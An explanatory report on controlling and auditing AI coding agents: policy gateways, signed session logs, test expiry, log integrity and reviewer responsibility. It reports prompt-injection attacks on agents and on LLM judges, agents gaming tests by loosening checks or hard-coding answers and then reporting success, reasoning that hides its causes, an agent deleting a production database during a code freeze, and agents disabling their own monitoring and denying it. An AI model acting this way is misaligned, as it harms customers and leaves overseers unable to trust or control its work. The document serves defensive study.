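Tether's perfect score covers only runs whose every action it can analyze, which excludes work with databases and programs left running in the background. Sistla and colleagues also refined their rules by trying them on runs from the same benchmarks, so both figures would probably be somewhat worse on unfamiliar tasks. The false alarms, though, are less troubling than they look. In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file that its task didn't mention, and many companies would want to know about that. Another 17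 came from commands such as a search through every folder, which opens secret files whether or not the agent uses what is in them.

The test used recorded runs, so it can't show whether an agent would have found another way to finish its task after a refusal. Sistla and colleagues give no figure for delay, but they say tracing slowed their experiments significantly and suggest faster methods.

### What a refusal costs

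An earlier Google system, *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), was tested on live agents, so its results show how many tasks the agents could still complete with its checks in place. A model turns an English security request into a short program and a list of conditions that the program must meet. A verifier then tries to prove that the program meets those conditions. During a session, the program checks each of the agent's actions before the action runs.

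The main test used ten agents in fields such as finance and commerce, with four kinds of attack, including malicious instructions in the user's request or in a tool's output. Without a defense, about half to two-thirds of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With VeriGuard, none did. The table shows the average share of tasks that the agents completed:

| Model | No attack | Attack, no defense | Attack, with VeriGuard |
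|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 56.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1% | 43.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 85.1% |

Three of the four models scored 9 to 15 percentage points lower than in undisturbed work. Some of that loss comes from the attacks, and VeriGuard wasn't tested without an attack, so the results don't show how much the defense would lower performance in normal use. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

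Asking a model whether each action broke the policy also stopped every attack, so this test gives no evidence that formal proof makes blocking more reliable. But agents completed fewer tasks with this simpler check, at 40% to 68%. Recognizing these attacks was easier than stopping the bad call without disrupting the rest of the task.

The way the system refuses a call affects both how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the task at the first violation left no tasks completed. Blocking only the offending call, without an explanation, brought completion to 44.6%. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan, without blocking the call, raised completion to 62.1%, but 11.9% of the attacks succeeded because nothing forced the agent to comply. Combining the block with this feedback stopped every attack and gave the 63.3%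 completion in the table. The payments company should therefore have its gateway refuse the individual call and return the reason, for example that this task permits pushes only to `agent/PAY-4127`.

Miculicich and colleagues describe the check during a session as lightweight, but they don't report how long it takes. It may not be very fast, because a language model first has to extract the program's inputs from the agent's text. The model can also misread those inputs. AgentCore avoids this risk by taking arguments directly from the tool call.

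### What the rules can't judge

AgentCore's rules can test a tool's declared inputs, but Cedar processes a thousand-line patch as text and can't evaluate what the code does. AgentCore can add a score from a content filter, which may catch an account number in a message, but the score is an estimate and doesn't establish whether code is correct. Tether also can't stop an agent from writing malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs they examined from one collection and 22.1% from the other would have required a judgment about content.

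A related problem is that a general-purpose shell tool such as `run_command` takes a line of text as its only argument, and that line might run the tests or delete the repository. If the line just starts a script, the command itself reveals almost nothing about the effects. The simplest remedy is to replace the shell with narrow tools such as `run_tests` and `push_commit`, whose arguments a rule can check.

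Where that is too restrictive, a company can limit the language scripts are written in. Kiteworks' *Runtime Policy Enforcement for Agentic AI Systems* describes Rex, which AWS released in May 2026. Rex runs scripts in a small language that has no direct access to the operating system, and checks every operation against a Cedar policy before running it. This suits maintenance scripts, but the payments agent has to run the project's existing tests, which are not written in that language. Tether's approach of observing what a command does is more promising for such work, although Tether is still a research prototype.

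These rules apply only to calls that reach the check. AWS states that AgentCore's enforcement covers the traffic routed through its gateway, so the gateway doesn't control a file editor or shell on the agent's own machine. Rules about history also don't cover requests between a gateway and hosted agents or tools in a different AWS account or region.

The company can close much of this gap by controlling credentials. If only the gateway holds the repository password, a tool that contacts the repository directly can't log in. The hosting service should also enforce its own branch rules, so that a push to main fails even if the gateway's rule is wrong. An engineer can test this setup by trying to push a harmless commit from the agent's machine without going through the gateway, using each credential stored there, and checking that every attempt fails.

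## Recording the agent sessions behind a change

The gateway's log shows which calls the payments agent made, and commit 41ab shows the resulting code, but only a task number links the two. An investigator who wants to know why the agent upgraded the library needs a record of its sessions, including the model and instructions it used. Running the agent again wouldn't settle the question, because the same request can lead to a different change.

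Harnesses usually keep a transcript of each session. Kainan and Hershman propose Agentic Process Evidence, a signed statement that ties those transcripts to the commit. It is the most detailed design of this kind so far, but they report no results from using it, and their employer sells the sort of registry it requires.

### Agentic Process Evidence

The design starts with a collector, a program that attaches to the harness and writes one log per session. The log holds the prompts, the model's recorded reasoning, its replies, and every tool call with its arguments and result. The collector can receive these events through hooks, read the harness's own transcript, or act as a proxy on the path to the model and tools. Each method misses whatever doesn't pass through it, such as a second agent that Ada starts in another program.

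Once the commit exists, the collector computes a digest of each log and signs an in-toto statement about the commit. A shortened version for the payments change might contain:

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [{
    "uri": "payments-co/payments/commit/41ab…",
    "digest": { "gitCommit": "41ab…" }
  }],
  "predicateType": "agentic-process v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "processType": "code-development",
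    "providers": [{
      "harness": { "name": "payments-harness", "version": "3.2" },
      "agent": { "name": "payments-agent", "version": "1.4" },
      "languageModels": [{
        "inferenceProvider": "vendor/model-5",
        "resolved": "vendor/model-5-20260901"
      }]
    }],
    "sessionsLogs": [{
      "uri": "session-logs/s-77.json",
      "digest": { "sha256": "c05e…" }
    }],
    "tools": [{ "name": "run_tests" }, { "name": "push_commit" }],
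    "contextArtifacts": [{
      "uri": "policies/coding-rules.md",
      "digest": { "sha256": "3b1f…" }
    }],
    "custom": { "requirements": [{ "issue": "PAY-4127" }] },
    "result": "COMPLETED",
    "owner": "ada@payments.example",
    "startTimestamp": "2026-10-13T11:22:00Z",
    "endTimestamp": "2026-10-13T12:00:00Z"
  },
  "createdAt": "2026-10-13T12:01:00Z",
  "createdBy": "session-collector"
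}
```

The two model fields record the model the harness requested and the exact version that responded, which can differ if the vendor updates a model without changing its name. `contextArtifacts` lists the instructions the agent received. The `owner` is the accountable person. This statement has no `reviewers` field because Ben hadn't reviewed the commit yet. In one of Kainan and Hershman's examples, the same developer is both owner and reviewer, which wouldn't satisfy two-party review.

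The format requires the harness's name and version but leaves the model, tools and instructions optional. A company that wants those facts has to require them in its own policy.

A registry stores the logs and statements. An investigator can start from a commit and find its statement, then the logs. The registry also needs to support searches in the other direction, so that if someone discovers that a tool the agent uses is malicious, the company can list every session that used it and every commit from those sessions.

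At the gate, a program checks that an authorized collector signed the statement, that the statement refers to the right commit, and that every log still matches its digest. A policy engine then applies the company's rules.

Kainan and Hershman recommend recording the commit that reaches the main branch, because developers often rewrite earlier ones. But if a company squashes branches, that commit doesn't exist yet when the merge gate runs. The company would therefore need one statement for the commit Ben reviews and another for the squashed commit on main, both citing the same logs.

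### Claims that expire when the code changes

A session record describes one commit, and its test results may not hold after the next one. Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, describe a tool that lets such results expire. Assay divides a repository into modules, which are roughly its folders, and works out which modules import code from which others. It ties each claim, such as "the refund tests pass", to a digest of the module and everything the module depends on. If module m imports modules d₁ and d₂, the digest is

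D(m) = H(content of m, D(d₁), D(d₂))

where H is an ordinary hash function. (Modules that import each other share one digest.) Suppose the refunds module imports the currency module. Any edit to the currency code changes the refunds digest, so the claim about the refund tests expires. A claim about the email module, which doesn't use currency code, remains valid.

For every module that the change could affect, Assay's merge gate then requires a current claim that someone other than the claim's author has accepted. The most far-reaching changes also need a person's approval. The gate does not use a language model to make its decision.

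Tiwari and colleagues edited random sets of modules in five open-source repositories and counted how many claims each method would require someone to check again. With four edited modules, the results were:

| What a claim depends on | Claims to recheck | Necessary rechecks missed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole repository | 100% | None |
| The module alone | 2.1–57.1% | 22.7–67.6% |
| The module and its dependencies | 7.9–81.9% | None |

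The savings vary widely because in some projects most modules depend on a few central ones. The zero in the last row is less impressive than it looks because the experiment used Assay's own import map to decide which rechecks were necessary, so it couldn't detect dependencies missing from the map. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that Assay can miss some, such as imports that a program chooses while it runs.

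They also scripted 12 scenarios in a small Python project. The gate let all three honest changes through and blocked all nine attempts to cheat. In one attempt, the script broke the code and substituted a placeholder for the test that would have caught the break. The remaining tests passed and a careless reviewer accepted the result, but the gate blocked the change because fewer tests had run than before. An agent could presumably get around this by adding enough placeholders to keep the count the same. The same team designed the cheats and the checks, and no real agent took part, so the result shows only that the checks work as intended.

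Two limits matter for the payments change. Assay's map covers only the repository's own code, so upgrading an outside library apparently wouldn't expire the refund claim unless the company tied that claim to the whole repository. Assay also signs its records with a shared secret key, so anyone who can check a record can also forge one. This makes the records poor evidence for an outside auditor.

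### Attribution formats and log links

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format from the maker of an AI code editor, records which model wrote which lines and can link them to the conversation that produced them. That would help if Ada had edited half of a file and the agent the other half. But the format has no signature field, and it doesn't specify where to store the records or what to do when a rebase changes a commit's identifier. Its examples identify code with MurmurHash, a fast hash function that isn't designed to resist deliberate forgery.

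OpenFab, the experimental tool that records human approvals as evidence, controls more of the process. According to TODO Group, it turns a request into a specification with automated checks, writes the code, and signs a record of how it wrote the code only if the checks pass. The record stays with the repository, so a company can verify it offline or after moving to another platform. But OpenFab also generates the specification, and if that doesn't match what Ada wants, the code can pass every check and still be wrong.

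The links from Copilot's commits to its session logs take the least work, and GitHub calls them permanent. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, users can archive these sessions but not delete them. The link contains no digest of the log, so the commit's signature covers only the link, and an auditor has to trust GitHub to keep the log unchanged.

| System | What the record is tied to | Evidence about the agent's work | Signature |
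|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Process Evidence | A commit | Full session logs, by digest | Yes |
| Assay | Modules and their dependencies | Commands run, with exit codes | Shared key |
| Agent Trace | Lines of code | Optional link to a conversation | None |
| OpenFab | The generated software | A record of how OpenFab produced it | Yes |
| GitHub's log links | A commit | Session logs that GitHub holds | On the commit only |

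The payments company could combine Agentic Process Evidence with Assay's idea of expiring claims, since an investigator needs to know what happened in the session and a gate must check whether the tests still apply.

### How often agents check their work

A session log can also show whether the agent tested its change before declaring it finished. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examines this in 45 sessions of Copilot's agent in VS Code, using every transcript on Khan's workstation from April to October 2026. It divides the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes.

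An episode counted as verified if the agent ran a check after its last successful code edit. The check could be running a test, compiling the code, running the changed program or opening a page in a browser. Rules sorted the episodes automatically, and the first version labeled 42.1% of them unverified. Khan inspected 30 of these without knowing the audit's overall result and found that only 20 were labeled correctly. The rules had missed many improvised checks, such as scripts whose names didn't look like tests.

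The fourth version labeled 25.1% unverified. Khan then inspected 30 episodes with each label and confirmed 25 of the "unverified" and 29 of the "verified" ones. Correcting for both kinds of error gives

0.251 × 25/30 + 0.749 × 1/30 ≈ 0.234

or 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%.

The agent also kept to-do lists. Of the 322 items it marked complete after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edits and the completion mark. This figure is less reliable, because the audits didn't cover to-do items and the definition is strict. If an agent marked three items complete and then tested them together, all three would count as unchecked.

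The study covers one developer and one product, so its rates may not apply elsewhere, and it couldn't detect checks the developer made outside the agent. "Verified" means only that a check ran, because the prototype didn't record whether it passed. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat an agent's "done" as evidence. Formal tests made up 4.5% of the checks, so a rule that accepted any check would be weak. The payments company should require the refund tests to run after the agent's last edit and pass.

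### What a signed log doesn't prove

Many agent systems lack basic protection for their logs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed. A hash chain, a common form of protection, links log entries by digest much as Git links commits, so an edit to an old entry is detectable. But the chain alone can't show that its newest entries are missing, because the links between the remaining entries are still valid.

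Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, produced this failure in a service that approves agents' tool calls. With the database set to confirm each record before saving it to disk, crashes in five runs erased the records of seven decisions the service had already returned. Every chain still passed verification. Normally, the service saves each record before answering and does not answer if the save fails. Across 70 runs with crashes, network failures and other faults, this design lost no records of returned decisions.

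Saving each decision before answering took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. On the test laptop, one customer could get about 58 decisions a second, which is probably plenty for the payments agent. In 287 cases, the service logged a decision but the client never received an answer, so an "allow" in the log doesn't prove that the action happened.

Events that never reach the recorder are a harder problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that testing completeness requires a record that the agent doesn't write. The payments company has two such records, the gateway's log and the source control platform's record of pushes, and should compare each with the session logs in both directions. A call that appears only in the gateway's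 log indicates a gap in the session log, while a gateway call that appears only in the session log may be invented. These comparisons can't detect an action that bypassed every recorder.

The company can also send the chain's latest digest to an outside party every hour, which would expose any later loss of the entries it covers. Zhao recommends a verdict of "undecidable" when records are missing, so an auditor who found no breach in an incomplete log would not report that the agent had followed the rules.

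Even a complete log may be false. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents, which found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Their own sample log contains an accidental illustration. It shows an agent writing a source file, but the digest it gives for the finished file is that of an empty one. This is presumably a placeholder, yet a signature on that log would be perfectly valid. The collector should therefore record the calls that the harness actually made, not the model's account of them. (Whether the model's recorded reasoning explains its actions is a separate question.)

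None of this helps if the agent can edit the log or use the signing key, so Kainan and Hershman put both where its tools can't access them. Session files on a developer's laptop don't meet that condition. According to GitHub, Copilot's command-line agent stores its sessions in the user's home directory, where the user can delete them. An agent with the same file permissions could also delete them. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes an alternative for large customers, who can send prompts, responses and tool calls from all Copilot clients to a collector of their choice.

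Trustworthy session logs can expose errors in other records. *Who Approved This?* (2026) searched transcripts at a financial technology startup for approval and merge commands that agents had issued. A manual check confirmed 29 of 30 sampled matches. If an agent on Ben's computer had used his login to approve the payments change, the platform would show an ordinary approval from Ben, and the session log might be the only evidence that the agent had issued it. But as the study points out, a match doesn't show who decided that the agent should issue the command. Ben might have read the code carefully and then asked his agent to click the button for him.

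### Secrets, privacy and retention

Detailed logs can contain passwords and access keys, which anyone who can read the logs may be able to use. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like such secrets in 1,326 records across 16 of their 45 sessions. Only 44 of those records were human prompts. The rest were the agent's messages and tool calls, since agents repeat secrets they encounter.

The Soei prototype removes message text, commands and file contents before storing anything. A search for secrets in the resulting record found no matches, and the record took up a fifth of the space. It could show that the payments agent ran a test after its last edit, but not why the agent upgraded the library. The company could keep a stripped record for routine checks. It could also keep the full log, removing any secrets it can detect and encrypting the rest so that only investigators can open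 it.

Redaction has to happen before signing, because it changes the log's digest. Kainan and Hershman present signed evidence as an advantage when a company must delete or amend logs, since the signed statement survives. The statement still preserves fields such as the model and tools, but nobody can reconstruct a conversation from its digest. Their gate would also block a change whose log no longer matched the signed digest.

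*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft standard for signed session logs, recommends keeping records for at least 12 months, as PCI DSS already requires for audit logs. It also warns that logs may contain personal data and that companies have to balance retention against privacy law. It quotes card-industry guidance, relevant to payments companies, that logs should, where possible, let an auditor examine an AI system's prompts and reasoning.

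Platform defaults may not suit either aim. GitHub's interface for downloading session data covers only the last 48 hours, so a company that relies on it has to copy the data regularly. But users can't delete cloud sessions, and by default anyone with access to the repository can read them. If a password appears in one, the company should replace the password immediately.

### Rules that a language model judges

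Some session rules, such as "upgrade a library only if the task requires it", are written in prose that a policy engine can't evaluate. Kainan and Hershman propose giving such rules to a language model or a trained classifier, which reads the session log and returns a verdict. A checker then signs the verdict as a separate statement that names the rule, the logs and the version of the evaluator.

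In their examples, the verdict is the word "ALIGNED" with no reasons. The payments company should also have the judge cite the log entries behind its verdict, so Ben can check them quickly. If the log shows that the refund test failed because of a known bug in the old library, the upgrade was probably justified.

A judge can be fairly accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because breaches are rare. Suppose the company makes 2,000 agent-written changes in a year and 1% of them break the rule. If the judge catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the other changes, it raises 18 correct alarms and 99 false ones. These rates and totals are invented, since Kainan and Hershman give no figures for accuracy.

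| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Follows the rule | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 117 | 1,883 | 2,000 |

Only 18 of the 117 flags, or about 15%, are correct. If the gate automatically blocked every flagged change, it would stop more than five sound changes for each bad one. The judge is still useful for selecting changes for closer human review, because a reviewer would find 18 of the 20 breaches by examining about 6% of the changes. Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the last two breaches, because nearly half the flags would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

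The company also has to measure the judge's error rates on its own logs. Reviewing flagged changes reveals the false alarms but not the missed breaches. Randomly checking unflagged changes is inefficient, since a sample of 100 would include one of the two missed breaches only about one time in ten. It would be better to add test logs with known breaches and count how many the judge catches. Some of these should contain text addressed to the judge, such as a comment in a library's documentation stating that the security team has already approved the upgrade, because an attacker could plant the same comment to get a harmful change past the judge.

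## Judging an agent's decision and assigning responsibility

The agent's fix to the payments service was wrong. The refund test had started to fail after a colleague changed how the service splits refunds. When a customer was due $10.00 back in three parts, the parts came to $3.33 each, or $9.99 in total. A check in the service stops a full refund unless the parts add up to exactly what the customer paid, so it stopped this one. The agent should have made the last part $3.34. Instead it upgraded the library that splits the amounts, and when the test still failed, it loosened the check:

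```
- if refunded != paid:
+ if abs(refunded - paid) > paid * 0.01:
      stop_refund()
```

The service now stops a refund only if the total is off by more than 1%. The test passes even though the customer loses a cent, because it checks only that the refund goes through. Six months later, an unrelated bug starts deducting 0.8% from every refund. A customer who returns a $5,000 purchase gets $4,960, and the service no longer catches the error because it is below the 1% threshold.

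None of the controls malfunctioned. Both Ada and Ben reviewed the finished change, so it met SLSA's two-party rule, and both gates applied the correct policy to genuine records.

| Record | What it truthfully shows | Why it doesn't expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Commit signature | The payments agent made commit 41ab | A signature covers a bad edit as well as a good one |
| Source provenance | Ada and Ben approved that exact commit | It doesn't show what they understood |
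| Test results | The refund test passed | The test doesn't check the total |
| Build provenance | Image 9f2c came from commit 41ab | The builder packaged the loosened check correctly |
| Gate log | The image met every condition in the policy | No condition concerns refund totals |
| Gateway log | The agent used permitted tools on its own branch | Its task allowed it to edit the refund code |
| Session evidence | The agent upgraded the library, loosened the check and reran the test | Only a reader who knows that refunds must be exact would object |

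Ben saw the changed line, but it looked reasonable because programmers often allow for rounding. Otsuka and colleagues call it a category error to assume that cryptographic correctness implies semantic correctness.

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a similar case. After the researchers corrupted a test, an agent made it pass by deleting a defense against login hijacking that its task required it to preserve. The agent then reported that all tests passed.

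### Fields, tests and purposes

Questions about the payments change differ in what it takes to settle them.

| What settles the question | Examples |
|---|---|
| Comparing fields | Did someone other than Ada approve the commit? Did the agent edit a protected file? |
| Running a test or checking a proof | Does a $10.00 refund in three parts go through? Do the parts always add up to the payment? |
| Judging the purpose | Must refunds be exact to the cent? Did "fix the failing test" include permission to change the check? Was the library upgrade worth its risk? |

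The company can often replace a question with an easier one. For example, it could put the code that checks amounts in a protected folder and require someone in finance to approve any edit. A gate can enforce that rule by checking which files changed and who approved the edit. The rule would also delay harmless edits, and the finance reviewer would still have to judge each one, but that reviewer would know the answer to the original question.

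Once finance has decided that refunds must be exact, a test can enforce the decision. The test could generate thousands of random amounts, instead of trying only $10.00, and check that the three parts of each amount add up to it. The agent's fix would fail for about two-thirds of them, because only amounts divisible by three cents split evenly.

An agent that can read the tests may write code that passes them but fails in real use. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this as the gap between an agent's pass rates on tests it can see and on held-out tests that combine features in realistic ways. In some cases, features worked separately but failed to share data, and in others, agents stored the visible tests' answers in a lookup table. The payments company should therefore keep some refund tests where the agent can't read them.

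A proof would cover every amount, but like the Cedar checks described earlier, it depends on a correct translation of the requirement. Biyani and Dvijotham's tool, SpecGuard, looks for contradictions between a task and its tests before an agent starts work. A model writes a formal specification from the task description and the code without seeing the tests. A separate run of the same model translates the tests, and the proof checker Lean determines whether the specification fails any of them.

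On programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, SpecGuard detected up to 72.8% of the contradictions and proved up to 51.1%, depending on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrongly found no contradiction in 8.1% of tasks, compared with 39.8% when the same model acted as a judge. However, SpecGuard returned "inconclusive" for another 34.9%, which implies that it detected slightly fewer contradictions than the judge (57% against 60%). Its advantage was that it flagged uncertain cases and supplied proofs others could check.

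Biyani and Dvijotham inspected 60 of the proofs by hand and judged 52 faithful to the original task and tests. SpecGuard also wouldn't have caught the payments mistake, because Ada's task and the test were compatible and a correct fix existed. To catch it, someone would first have had to write down the rule that the service never completes a full refund unless the total equals the payment, and the company would then have needed a proof that the service follows that rule.

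Questions about purpose are hardest to replace with rules when they arise only once. A company can write a permanent rule about refund totals, but it can't anticipate every reason for upgrading a library. A language model can flag suspicious cases, though it also raises the false alarms described earlier, and someone who understands the service still has to decide.

### Whether recorded reasoning explains the choice

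An investigator may check the session log for the agent's reasoning. If the agent wrote, "The difference is only rounding, so a 1% tolerance is appropriate," that might be why it loosened the check. But it might also have looked for any edit that would make the test pass and then written a plausible justification.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favors a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

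*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate varied from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. An investigator therefore has good reason to keep the agent's reasoning as well as its final message.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) notes that changing how responses are classified can shift the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points.

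Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. When they replaced all of this reasoning with an ellipsis, the model's answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so the reasoning had affected the answer even though it left out one cause. They also sampled 16 responses to each question. One small model mentioned a professor's hint at least once nearly 90% of the time, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or formatting.

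This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning worthless, but it is less reassuring to the payments investigator, who has only one log of one session. If the agent left out the real reason for its edit, it matters little to the investigator whether the text was deceptive or incomplete.

Even accurate reasoning may not show which step mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had models solve math problems, then restarted them 50 times from each step and counted how often they reached the original answer. In one solution, the model twice suggested it might have made a mistake. The first suggestion didn't change the probability of reaching its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Other models that read such solutions did better than a simple baseline at picking out the important steps, but fell well short of the best achievable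 score.

The payments company could use this method after a serious incident if it had saved the agent's context and could still run the same model version. It could restart the agent 50 times from the point where the upgrade failed. If the agent loosened the check in 45 runs, the company would know the problem was recurring, whatever reasoning the agent originally gave. Du and colleagues mostly studied models with at most 8 billion parameters on math, so the method may not work as well for long coding sessions.

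Asking the agent for a report takes less effort. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude models programming tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass. In 55 runs, a model passed anyway by writing code that made an exception for the faulty test. When the harness then prompted the model for a final report on what had changed and why, all 55 reports disclosed the exception. Before that prompt, Sonnet and Opus had not disclosed it in any of their 52 cases.

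The harness should therefore always ask the agent about its work. A good question for the payments agent would be whether it had made any check less strict. But the agents in Ghosh's study had written blatant exceptions, and an agent that considers its tolerance legitimate may not mention it. Some agents also misreport their work unprompted. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 real transcripts and found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions. Ben should use the agent's report to decide where to look in the code, but still check the code himself.

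### When an agent misreads its authority

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was testing an AI coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database during a code freeze. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run unauthorized commands and had panicked when its queries came back empty.

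An investigator shouldn't treat "panicked" as a finding about the cause. The agent wrote that explanation after the event, and it was also wrong when it told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, since he did so himself.

SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* says that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes. It could still make them because development and production shared a database, which gave it direct access to production. Replit has since separated the two, and according to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database. A reviewer can now check whether the agent used the production database by comparing addresses, instead of deciding what the agent should have understood from its instructions.

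In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one agent had then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Instructions can also conflict without anyone noticing. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to prepare a release but not publish it, when the project's own release instructions end with the command to publish. The payments agent faced a less obvious ambiguity. In her request, Ada let it edit the refund code but didn't say whether it could change what counted as a correct refund. The company could have the gateway stop the agent and ask Ada before letting it edit a check on amounts.

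### Who should answer for the change

The requester, the approver, the company and the model's provider could each be held responsible for the short refunds. The agent can't pay compensation or face a penalty. Otsuka and colleagues note that agents have no legal personhood and that, as of April 2026, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. Customers who are owed money can still seek it from the company, because it took their payments.

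The company should repay them regardless of what it concludes about its employees. It chose to use the agent, decided how much work each reviewer would have, and left the checks on amounts unprotected. It also has any statutory duties that apply.

The case against the model's provider is weaker here than it was against Replit. Replit supplied both the agent and the database setup, so it could have prevented the deletion. Its chief executive called the incident unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). The provider of the payments model had no way to know the company's refund rule. It would be more responsible if it knew that the model often weakened checks to pass tests and hadn't told its customers.

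Ada is better placed than the provider because she knows what the service is for. She asked for a passing test when she needed a correct refund, and she approved the result. Ben didn't set the task, but he could have refused the change or asked why the check needed a tolerance.

One proposal is to hold whoever signs an approval responsible for the change. This gives an investigator someone to question and the signer a reason to read the code. It also prevents Ada, Ben and the provider from each blaming the agent. Jarmak describes a similar practice in open-source work, where a maintainer who adopts someone else's fix is responsible for accepting it, while the original author keeps the credit. By the same reasoning, Ada and Ben would be responsible for code that neither of them wrote.

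The objection is that a signature can hold people responsible for changes they couldn't realistically check. Companies can produce changes faster than reviewers can read them, as He and colleagues found. Jarmak warns that after an incident, organizations often blame the engineer who approved the action or happened to be on call, even if that person lacked the time or authority to prevent it. Naming a reviewer who can't see the evidence or stop the action "legitimizes the decision without reducing its risk".

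Jarmak uses four conditions to judge whether a reviewer has real control. The reviewer must be able to stop or change the action, have access to the evidence, be free to use their own judgment, and intend and be prepared to do the job. Ben could block the merge and read the code. But if he had forty other changes waiting and his manager expected them all by evening, he had little freedom to use his own judgment.

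Supporters of the signature rule can reply that code review gives people unusually good access to evidence. As Jarmak points out, a reviewer can read the exact change, run tests and delay the merge. This reply is convincing for the loosened check, which was one line in one of three files, but much less so for the code inside the upgraded library. Even to judge the check, Ben needed to know that refunds must be exact, which wasn't stated in the code.

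A sensible compromise is to have each signature cover a specific responsibility. Ada could confirm that the change does what the payments service needs, and Ben could confirm that he read the three files and found no fault in the code. Neither would vouch for the whole library. The company would answer for everything that nobody had the time or knowledge to check, and the manager who set Ben's workload would have to explain it. The drawback is that people can still sign a specific statement without thinking about it.

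When someone is responsible for something they can't control, Jarmak proposes giving them the missing control or moving the responsibility to someone who has it. The company can find such mismatches by occasionally adding a known error, such as a loosened check, to a change under review and removing the error before the merge. If Ben misses these errors only on busy days, he needs fewer reviews. If he misses them even with plenty of time, the company should give responsibility for payment amounts to someone in finance.
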